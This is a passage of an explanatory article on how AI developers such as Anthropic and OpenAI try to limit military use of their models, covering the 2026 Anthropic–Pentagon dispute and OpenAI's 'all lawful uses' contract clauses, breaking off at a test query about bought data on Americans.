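# Can an AI developer's limits on military use mean anything if it permits other military uses?

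## What does a developer restrict when it restricts military use?

Several developers of large AI models sell them to armed forces, allowing some military uses and forbidding others. In the United States, the main sellers are Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). The argument is mainly about sales to the Pentagon, formally the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

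The exclusions that come up most often are fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Fully autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Mass domestic surveillance is the large-scale collection or analysis of data about people inside the country, without individual suspicion. Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over these two exclusions in early 2026.

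Unlike a missile manufacturer, an AI developer sells a product with many purposes. The same model can draft a leave request or rank buildings to bomb, so any limit has to apply to the use, which happens on the customer's side.

### From paperwork to weapons

Office work probably has the most users of any military use of AI. The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memorandum of 9 January describes GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that officials claimed a 1,775% rise in AI use by June, though adoption remained under 50%. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon announced a trial in October of AI for managing the classification of documents.

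In logistics, a model forecasts which spare parts will run short or routes fuel. In intelligence analysis, it translates, summarises and cross-references reports, images and intercepted messages. Cyber operations include both defending one's own networks and breaking into an adversary's, and a model good at finding software flaws helps with either. In planning, a model drafts and compares courses of action for a commander.

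Target selection is a step closer to violence. The model finds or ranks things to attack, and a person approves the attack. This is a kind of decision-support system, software that presents options to a human who decides. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) lists "initial targeting agents" among the first products of its work with the Indo-Pacific Command. At the far end of the range, software controls the weapon itself. The Pentagon is building a command focused on such weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. It is due to start operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Humans will pilot many of those drones remotely, so the command's name doesn't indicate how many of its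 weapons will be fully autonomous.

The Pentagon buys AI for projects that span several of these steps. Agent Network, one of the seven priority projects in the January memorandum, covers battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of finding, tracking and attacking a target. A developer that wants to permit planning and forbid weapon control has to allow some parts of this project and forbid others.

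### Five places to put a limit

A developer can write a limit into its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models, or negotiate one into a contract with a particular customer. It can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also use software or staff to monitor what people ask the model to do. Finally, it can control access by deciding who gets an account and keeping the power to cut one off.

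| Place | Who can change the limit | Who can see a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage policy | The developer alone, at any time | Only those who see the use itself; the public can read the rule but not the prompts |
| Contract | Developer and customer together | The customer; the developer only if the contract gives it reports or logs |
| Training | The developer, by retraining; also anyone who holds a copy of the model and can retrain it | The user, who meets a refusal; possibly nobody, if the model does not recognise the task |
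| Monitoring | The developer or the host of the model, as far as the customer allows | Whoever reads the logs |
| Access | Whoever issues accounts or runs the servers | The same party, which sees who connects but not always why |

The usage policy is the easiest of these to read and to drop, since a developer can change it without anyone else's consent. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a comparable ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* recounts.

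A contract is harder for one party to change alone, but outsiders rarely see it. Most of what the public knows about the wording of the Pentagon's AI contracts comes from more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit and published in September 2026.

In two of those documents, which concern training, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model would refuse military requests. Both the Pentagon and OpenAI replied that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision. If so, the drafts don't show how OpenAI's model behaves today, though they still suggest that the Pentagon regarded refusals as negotiable. Refusal also has a more basic weakness, because the model judges a request by the text it receives. A question about which part of a bridge would fail first looks much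 the same whether it comes from a maintenance engineer or from someone planning a strike.

The documents contain almost nothing about monitoring. An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February 2026, part of its later agreement for classified networks, has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section. This is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because the government had not yet handed over the equivalent classified-network documents for the others.

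Control of access looks like the firmest of the five, since a developer that can switch a model off does not have to persuade anybody. It is also the one the government has moved most directly to remove. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. The same passage rules out material modification without the government's knowledge and approval. This also limits training, since retraining a deployed model to refuse more requests would presumably count as modifying it.

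### Between the developer and the soldier

Restricting military use is more complicated when the developer doesn't deal with the user directly, which is often the case. A developer trains a model, and a cloud provider may host it on servers approved for secret data. A prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the Pentagon, then builds the model into a larger product for a military unit to use.

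The Pentagon's account of its purchases shows that it commonly gets AI models through other software platforms. When the CDAO (2025) announced direct awards to four developers, it added that models were also reaching combatant commands and the Joint Staff through an Army workspace run on Ask Sage, a platform that offers government users a choice of models. The rest of the department got them inside existing data systems, including Advana, an analytics platform, and Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software, which ran Claude until 2026.

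An intelligence analyst working in Maven uses Palantir's software under a contract between Palantir and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms bound the company that bought access to Claude. For a limit to reach the analyst, each party in the chain has to include it in its agreement with the next. If one party leaves it out, the developer may have a complaint against its direct customer, but it has no agreement with the unit that used the model. The developer also sees less of how the model is used, because requests arrive through another company's product, perhaps without the context that would show their purpose. On a classified network, it may see no requests at all.

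The government can apply its terms along the same chain more easily. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, expressly including contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors. The January memorandum tells programme managers to insist on modular designs, so that they can replace a component "at commercial velocity" without the prime contractor's help. The stated reason is to keep up with new models, but modularity would also make it quicker to replace a model whose developer objected to something.

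### What the Pentagon bought in July 2025

The main direct agreements date from 14 July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under each agreement, not necessarily what it paid. The announcement mentioned "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, but gave almost no detail.

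The Intercept published documents in which four companies, including Google, agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The companies gave the Pentagon access to their best language models and also sold it advice. Engineers and policy experts from all four were to join tabletop exercises, which are crises simulated in a meeting room, and the companies were to brief officials on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading. Google was to report on adversaries' AI techniques and teach seminars on responsible use. In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.

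The firms also promised to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to this in particular because she sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report on the dangers of their own products. She would prefer that the public rely on independent assessments.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, thinks the closeness of the collaboration casts doubt on the developers' limits. She points out that the companies had agreed to help build "autonomous systems" long before they began to speak of firm red lines. The wording of the agreements partly supports her. All four name autonomous systems, alongside intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, as an area in which to refine the models. But an autonomous system may be an unarmed supply vehicle or a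 surveillance drone, so the phrase alone does not show that anyone agreed to build a weapon that picks its own targets. The agreements do show that the developers worked closely with the Pentagon and could learn a lot about how it planned to use their models, though that is different from seeing what individual officers typed.

Later versions of the agreements added deliverables that the government has redacted. In negotiations over a follow-up deal for classified networks, Anthropic insisted on its two exclusions and lost the business.

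### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012, before developers wrote their own limits. The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that such systems let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

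The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and another round of approval before fielding. Some are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a base or a crewed ship. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent, as Breaking Defense reported in 2023.

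So the directive sets up a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. It neither bans them nor requires a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, makes both points about the original version, and the policy section of the 2023 text contains no such ban or requirement either. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cites the directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been in the loop. That may accurately describe practice, but the directive does not require it.

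"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal definition, and the vagueness is deliberate. US diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The boundary between the categories is also unclear. In the article's example, a drone swarm is sent against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether a human has still selected the targets. The article also describes a drone, Anduril's Altius, that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself but that users operate with a person approving each strike. Whether it counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how the military runs it, so a developer whose model was inside it could not tell by inspecting the hardware.

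Much of the range falls outside the directive. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, and a model that only recommends targets seems to belong in the last group. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for extending the directive to software that commands weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive binds only the Pentagon and not the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

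It is hard to judge from outside how strictly the Pentagon applies the rule, because it says little about which weapons have gone through review (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 finding by a congressional watchdog that Pentagon weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow the department's broader AI guidelines.

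The directive may change, because the June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, or by about 3 September 2026. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December.

### "Any lawful use"

The January memorandum brought the Pentagon's rules into direct conflict with the developers' limits. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services.

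The memorandum's reasoning is mostly about speed. Hegseth described military AI as a race, wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The clause also rests on an argument about responsibility. The official quoted by NOTUS said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool.

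Under an "any lawful use" clause, a developer's own limits add nothing unless the contract makes exceptions for them, and the limits in dispute mostly concern uses that US law does not clearly forbid. Fully autonomous weapons are the clearest example. The main restriction on the Pentagon's use of them is Directive 3000.09, which is internal policy, not statute. The January memorandum also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. The memorandum does not mention the directive, and there is no sign that the board has acted on it. Still, a developer that accepts the clause and trusts the directive to keep a human in charge is relying on a rule that its customer wrote and can change.

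## What did Anthropic permit, and what did it refuse?

Anthropic began with strict rules for government customers and loosened them over about a year and a half. Through every revision, it barred the Pentagon from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop either limit and lost its Pentagon business as a result.

### How the terms loosened

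Anthropic's ordinary usage policy forbids customers to design weapons or surveil people without their consent, among other things. Anthropic made its first exceptions for governments in June 2024. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes them as contract terms that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The rest of the usage policy still applied, including its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, an Anthropic help page on the same arrangement, also lists domestic surveillance among the uses that remained prohibited.

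In 2024 Anthropic permitted no weapons work, even for the military, and its ban on domestic surveillance was not limited to mass surveillance. The limits it defended in 2026 were what remained of these broader bans.

The help page also lists what Anthropic considers before it relaxes its terms for an agency. The list includes whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, what safeguards and democratic oversight exist, and whether the agency is willing to "engage in ongoing dialogue with Anthropic". The last of these is close to what the Pentagon later objected to, a supplier that expected a continuing say in how its customer used the product.

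In November 2024 a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services brought Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. It does not seem to have changed the terms, which still centred on foreign intelligence analysis, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*. Anthropic then built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon was using them through other companies' platforms by March 2025, and Anthropic announced them publicly that June. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) suggests uses from "strategic planning and operational support" to threat assessment, and says the models "refuse less" when handling classified information. Because the models refused less, more of the restriction had to come from the contract.

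The limit on surveillance was the first of the two to cause friction. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reported that law enforcement agencies already felt stifled by the usage policy in 2025. Anthropic kept loosening its policy in other areas. That October, Axios' *Anthropic plans national security expansion* (2025), citing one unnamed source, described four planned changes. Defence customers, who had previously used Claude for work like analysing threats, would be able to conduct cyber operations with it, with a human in the loop. Claude could make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyse it. Customers could also generate war games and training material, and test possible future uses in a closed environment.

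At least part of this plan was in force by January 2026. The usage policy for the platforms that supplied the Pentagon then permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the order in August in Anthropic's lawsuit over its supply chain risk designation. Lin also recorded that the Pentagon's terms had always contained the two limits. Until the negotiations began, the Pentagon had therefore used Claude under both limits without treating either as a security problem.

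### The demand and the concessions

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon started discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform for staff across the department. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would cover the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, the Pentagon then extended the demand from GenAI.mil to every current and future deployment of Claude.

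Anthropic agreed to most of this. Its 2024 terms give some idea of what it had to give up, and so does an account from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. In an August 2026 podcast interview, he recalled opening the existing contracts and finding "25 pages of restrictions", including bans on using Claude for battlefield management and missile defence. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Michael was telling a story to a friendly audience, and a page count is a poor measure of how much the terms forbade. But his account is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions and kept two, because he was describing the contracts before the concessions.

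From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over those two limits by email and traded draft contract language. The emails became public in a court filing at the end of June. The exchange started slowly, partly because Amodei fell ill in December, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). On 14 January Michael asked whether the company was closer to a revised position. Amodei replied the next day with a detailed case for keeping both limits.

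Michael answered that this was "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026). He added that the Pentagon does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons, which suggests that Anthropic had proposed to treat defensive weapons more leniently. In a 15 February email excerpted in *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), Amodei worried that some of Anthropic's intent had "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language".

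The Pentagon was pushing four leading developers, including Anthropic, to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", even weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). But Claude was then reportedly the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified systems, so a refusal by Anthropic mattered more than one by any other developer would have.

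### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit.

Anthropic set the weapons limit mainly because of concerns about reliability. A language model samples its answers from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and some will be confidently wrong. The complaint makes this point and adds that Anthropic had neither trained nor tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. A human who approves each attack has a chance to catch an error before it kills someone.

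The public refusal of 26 February, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day, but that today's models were not reliable enough to power them and the necessary guardrails did not exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but said the Pentagon had not accepted.

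A sceptic could point out that not having tested a model for a task doesn't show that it would fail. Judging by the complaint, Anthropic inferred that Claude would be unreliable in weapons from the errors that language models generally make. The inference seems reasonable given the stakes, but the Pentagon had grounds to ask for evidence about this particular use, which the joint research might have produced.

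Anthropic set the surveillance limit mainly for legal and political reasons. Amodei told Michael by email that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address". His public statement gives the example of the detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations that the US government can buy without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and in the past nobody had enough analysts to combine them for a whole population. A capable model can do that automatically. The law that permits the purchases dates from a time when the labour needed to combine the records protected most people. Amodei argued that, to the extent such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

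Anthropic also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and the complaint adds that AI can amplify the effect of any mistake. But these technical concerns were secondary. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and that objection would still apply if the model were more accurate.

The case for the weapons limit gets weaker as models become more reliable, and Amodei more or less said that Anthropic would expect to lift it. Better models strengthen the case for the surveillance limit, at least until Congress changes the law.

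Anthropic was not entirely consistent about why it objected. In the 15 January email, Amodei presented both proposals as coming from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from a wish to second-guess how the Pentagon conducts operations. In the lawsuit, Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Both reasons can be true, but a customer will take them differently, because it can help a supplier fix an unreliable product and can do very little about the supplier's values. The Pentagon responded almost entirely to the objection about values.

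### The Pentagon's objection

The Pentagon said publicly that it wanted neither of the two uses, only to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 26 February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (post reproduced by Finviz).

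Pentagon officials said they didn't sign because the issue was who makes military decisions. At the meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. Three days later he wrote on X that Anthropic's "true objective" was a veto over military operations, and that such decisions belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Michael also complained that month, in a remark carried by Space War, about a company that sells to the Department of War but won't "let it do Department of War things". In the August interview he compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that when the Pentagon buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the manufacturer does not tell it where to fly.

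Officials also had a practical objection, which may be their best. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes one as saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." An officer in the middle of an attack has no time to check whether a supplier's contract allows the next step. Michael's example was a Chinese hypersonic missile that had to be intercepted within two minutes. He alleges that Anthropic's answer was to telephone the company. Anthropic calls this "patently false", and its spokesman said that every version of its proposed contract language would have permitted missile defence.

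The blogger CDR Salamander recognised the problem from his service with the NATO-led force in Kabul. Several countries had sent troops to Afghanistan with national caveats, or conditions on what those troops could do. A district might have 2,500 soldiers on paper but only 100 whom a planner could send into combat. Planning around the caveats was part of his job, and he calls such restrictions stupid.

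It is less clear how much of this applies to the two limits Anthropic kept. Caveats hurt planners in Kabul because they affected ordinary operations. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two limits had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of Claude, and Lin's order mentions no mission that either had blocked. The missile example shows that a badly drafted weapons limit would be dangerous, but the Pentagon might still have been able to accept one that exempted missile defence.

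The aircraft comparison also fits the weapons limit better than the surveillance limit. Aircraft makers tell their customers what an aircraft cannot safely do, and the weapons limit was partly a warning of that kind, though an air force is free to ignore a warning and Anthropic's contract did not allow that. The surveillance limit was a private company's judgement about how the government should treat its citizens, on a practice Congress had not forbidden, and aircraft manuals contain no equivalent. Someone who thinks elected officials should settle such questions will find the Pentagon's objection strongest here, whatever they think of surveillance.

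In his memorandum of 2 March, which supplied the government's rationale for the designation, Michael also wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms that constrained the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law", and had grown again when the company asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic did insist on such terms, but the District Court found no evidence that it had sought to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy.

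### From the ultimatum to "very close"

The 24 February meeting was cordial, according to a person who spoke to the Associated Press for PBS's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech*. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until about five o'clock on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it considers essential to national security. Amodei pointed out in his statement that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied Claude was indispensable.

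Over the next three days the Pentagon sent new drafts. In a later interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *Full interview Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Pentagon feud*, Amodei said one draft seemed on the surface to meet Anthropic's terms but contained phrases like "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". If a contract bans mass domestic surveillance except where the Pentagon deems it appropriate, the Pentagon decides when the ban applies, and the contract in effect allows "all lawful uses" again. In an email to Michael on 26 February, Amodei objected that the department's language seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

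Amodei published his refusal the same day, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. O'Brien (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* that the company was not walking away from the talks. Amodei promised to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. Michael responded by calling him a liar with a God complex.

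The last point of disagreement seems to have been over data rather than weapons. Briefly's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* quotes a magazine report that Anthropic learned on the Friday afternoon that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data collected from Americans. That data could include their questions to chatbots, search histories, GPS-tracked movements and credit-card transactions. Anthropic refused, and the deal collapsed. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products before the deadline passed, and Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later.

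If that report is right, it helps explain how Parnell could disclaim mass surveillance while the negotiators failed to agree on it. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, but Amodei's main example, the analysis of records the government has bought, is largely legal. The two men probably meant different things by the term, and a promise to avoid illegal surveillance would not have covered the practice that worried Anthropic.

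After the break, Amodei and Michael went back to exchanging drafts. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached updated contract language, and said he was running out of time. Hegseth had signed the formal designation the day before, and his letter notifying Anthropic arrived at 8:48 p.m. on 4 March.

Lin found Michael's email hard to reconcile with his description, two days earlier, of a hostile company that posed an unacceptable threat. The email also counts against seeing the dispute as a clash of incompatible principles, because Michael evidently believed that some wording would satisfy both sides. Lin's order does not reproduce the draft Michael attached, so it is unclear which side had changed its position. The Pentagon may have accepted a limit that it had described as an intolerable veto, or Anthropic may have softened one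 that it had described as a matter of conscience. Michael may also have been too optimistic about reaching an agreement, and Anthropic sued five days later.

### "Mass", "fully" and "Americans"

Anthropic described its two limits in several ways over the years, and the differences affect what they cover.

| Text | Weapons | Surveillance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's help page on government exceptions | "the design or use of weapons" | "domestic surveillance" |
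| Amodei's statement, 26 February 2026 | "fully autonomous weapons" | "mass domestic surveillance" |
| Anthropic's complaint, 9 March 2026 | "lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight" | "surveillance of Americans en masse" |
| The District Court's order, 27 August 2026 | "lethal autonomous warfare" | "mass surveillance of Americans" |

Anthropic's weapons limit applies only to fully autonomous weapons. Amodei defined these as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", so that software both chooses the targets and attacks them. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. The limit would therefore allow a drone whose pilot chooses the target and whose software steers the final approach. It would also allow a decision-support system that ranks a hundred targets, if a person then approves each attack.

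Anthropic's limit is hard to apply to a weapon that chooses and attacks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 classes this as an autonomous weapon, but it might not count as fully autonomous under Anthropic's limit. The complaint's objection covers only autonomous warfare "without human oversight", and an operator who can stop the weapon provides some oversight. If Anthropic reads its rule this way, the rule is narrower than the Pentagon's category, and one person could supervise many such weapons without breaching it.

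The word "lethal" appears in the complaint and the court order but not in Amodei's statement. The word presumably doesn't cover systems that destroy incoming missiles or unmanned drones, which would fit with Anthropic's willingness to permit missile defence.

Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance does not specify how many people count as "mass". It clearly covers a system that builds a profile of every resident of a state, but not surveillance of a particular suspect. A search of bulk phone location data for the four hundred people who attended a protest falls between these cases. It would identify few people, but it would run over the data of millions, nearly all of them under no suspicion. Anthropic's reported refusal to let Claude analyse bulk data on Americans suggests that it would consider the size of the data set as well as the number of people singled out. But Anthropic has not said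 so in its public descriptions of the limit, so a customer could interpret the word differently.

"Domestic" and "Americans" don't mean the same thing, though Anthropic has used them interchangeably. "Domestic" covers a foreign student in Ohio, who isn't American, but not an American working in Berlin.

Anthropic's surveillance limit does not cover foreigners abroad. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supports the use of AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", and the exceptions of 2024 began with that kind of work. Some of his reasons for the limit seem to apply to foreigners too. A model can misread a Brazilian's records as easily as an American's, and US law gives the Brazilian less protection. The distinction is easier to defend on democratic grounds, since a government that can watch its whole electorate could use what it learns to stay in power, and foreigners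 don't vote in US elections. That may be a good reason to put Americans first, but this limit would not stop the Pentagon from having Claude analyse the movements of everyone in a foreign city.

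## What does OpenAI's "all lawful uses" agreement exclude?

In 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. The ban was blunt, but readers could tell roughly what it covered. By that October the company was pitching its products to the US military and had just hired a chief information security officer who had spent a decade at Palantir, according to Fortune (2024). In July 2025 it signed one of the Pentagon's four prototype agreements.

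On 27 February 2026, a few hours after the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to put OpenAI's models on classified networks. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that they had started negotiating only two days earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the same two limits that the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic. Whether the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI depends on a few sentences in the contract.

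### The published clauses

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day, lists three red lines and quotes two paragraphs of the contract. The red lines are flat prohibitions, but the quoted contract wording includes conditions.

| OpenAI's red line | Wording in the contract | When the wording bars the use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | When it conflicts with the surveillance laws, executive order and Pentagon directives that the clause lists |
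| Directing autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" | Where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| High-stakes automated decisions | The system will not "assume other high-stakes decisions" | Where the same authorities require a human to approve the decision |

The quoted text begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to the law, to the Pentagon's operational needs and to "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that these qualifiers add little. The reference to the law repeats the word "lawful", and the operational needs are whatever the Pentagon's operations require. No established protocols for this kind of AI exist yet, and the military could probably write them itself.

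The weapons clause is narrower than the red line. It covers only weapons that the model directs "independently", and only where some rule "requires human control". The main candidate for such a rule is Directive 3000.09, but its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", not human control. OpenAI could argue that human judgment over the use of force is a form of human control. If that argument failed, it would be hard to name a weapon that the clause excludes today.

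The contract then cites the directive, dated 25 January 2023, for the rule that autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must be rigorously tested before deployment. This is a condition on how the Pentagon fields such weapons, and a weapon that passes the tests meets it.

OpenAI's example of a high-stakes automated decision is a "social credit" system, which scores citizens to determine how they are treated. Using such a system would breach the contract only if a law, regulation or Pentagon policy required a person to approve the scores.

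The second paragraph, on intelligence work, commits the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and several other authorities, including the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Executive Order 12333. The latter is a presidential order under which agencies do much of their foreign spying. The paragraph also rules out domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army as police, and other laws allow it.

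Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that Executive Order 12333 was the basis for several programmes that gathered data on millions of people, and that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision of FISA. The National Security Agency (NSA) ran these programmes, and OpenAI says its agreement does not cover the NSA. But the programmes show that a promise to follow the listed laws is compatible with very large-scale surveillance.

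### What a clause adds when it repeats the law

The contract permits only lawful uses, so a clause that bars a use only where the law already bars it doesn't change what is permitted. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, described the published wording as "all lawful use" followed by text that is "not really operative except as window dressing". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told Howard and Versweyveld that he thought this reading was right.

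Such a clause can still have some effect. If an officer uses the model in a way that violates an internal Pentagon policy but no statute, the clause makes this a breach of contract by the Pentagon as well as an internal disciplinary matter. OpenAI then has grounds to complain and, by its own account, to terminate the contract. The clause may also help OpenAI justify technical filters that enforce the same policy.

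Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, says the only real restriction in the published text, beyond obeying the law, is Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change "whenever it wants". The Pentagon could therefore get around a restriction by changing the policy first.

In its statement, OpenAI defends tying its limits to the law by arguing that the way forward "requires deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process". Limits that follow the law leave the hard decisions to the institutions that make it. They also avoid the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic, that a private company was setting rules for the military. This is a respectable position about who should decide, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement" for classified AI, because a company that leaves the limits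 to the government hasn't added any of its own.

The position also depends on someone outside the Pentagon settling what is lawful, which often doesn't happen in national security. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying data about Americans, and that no independent court has ruled on the practice. Altman's comments on this were hard to reconcile. According to thezvi, Altman said it was not OpenAI's place to interpret the law, but also that OpenAI would refuse an unconstitutional use even if the Pentagon considered it legal.

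### A test: bought data about Americans

Suppose a military command buys location and travel records from a data broker, and an analyst asks the model which people in them visited a certain mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York. Carson came up with this query to test the contract.

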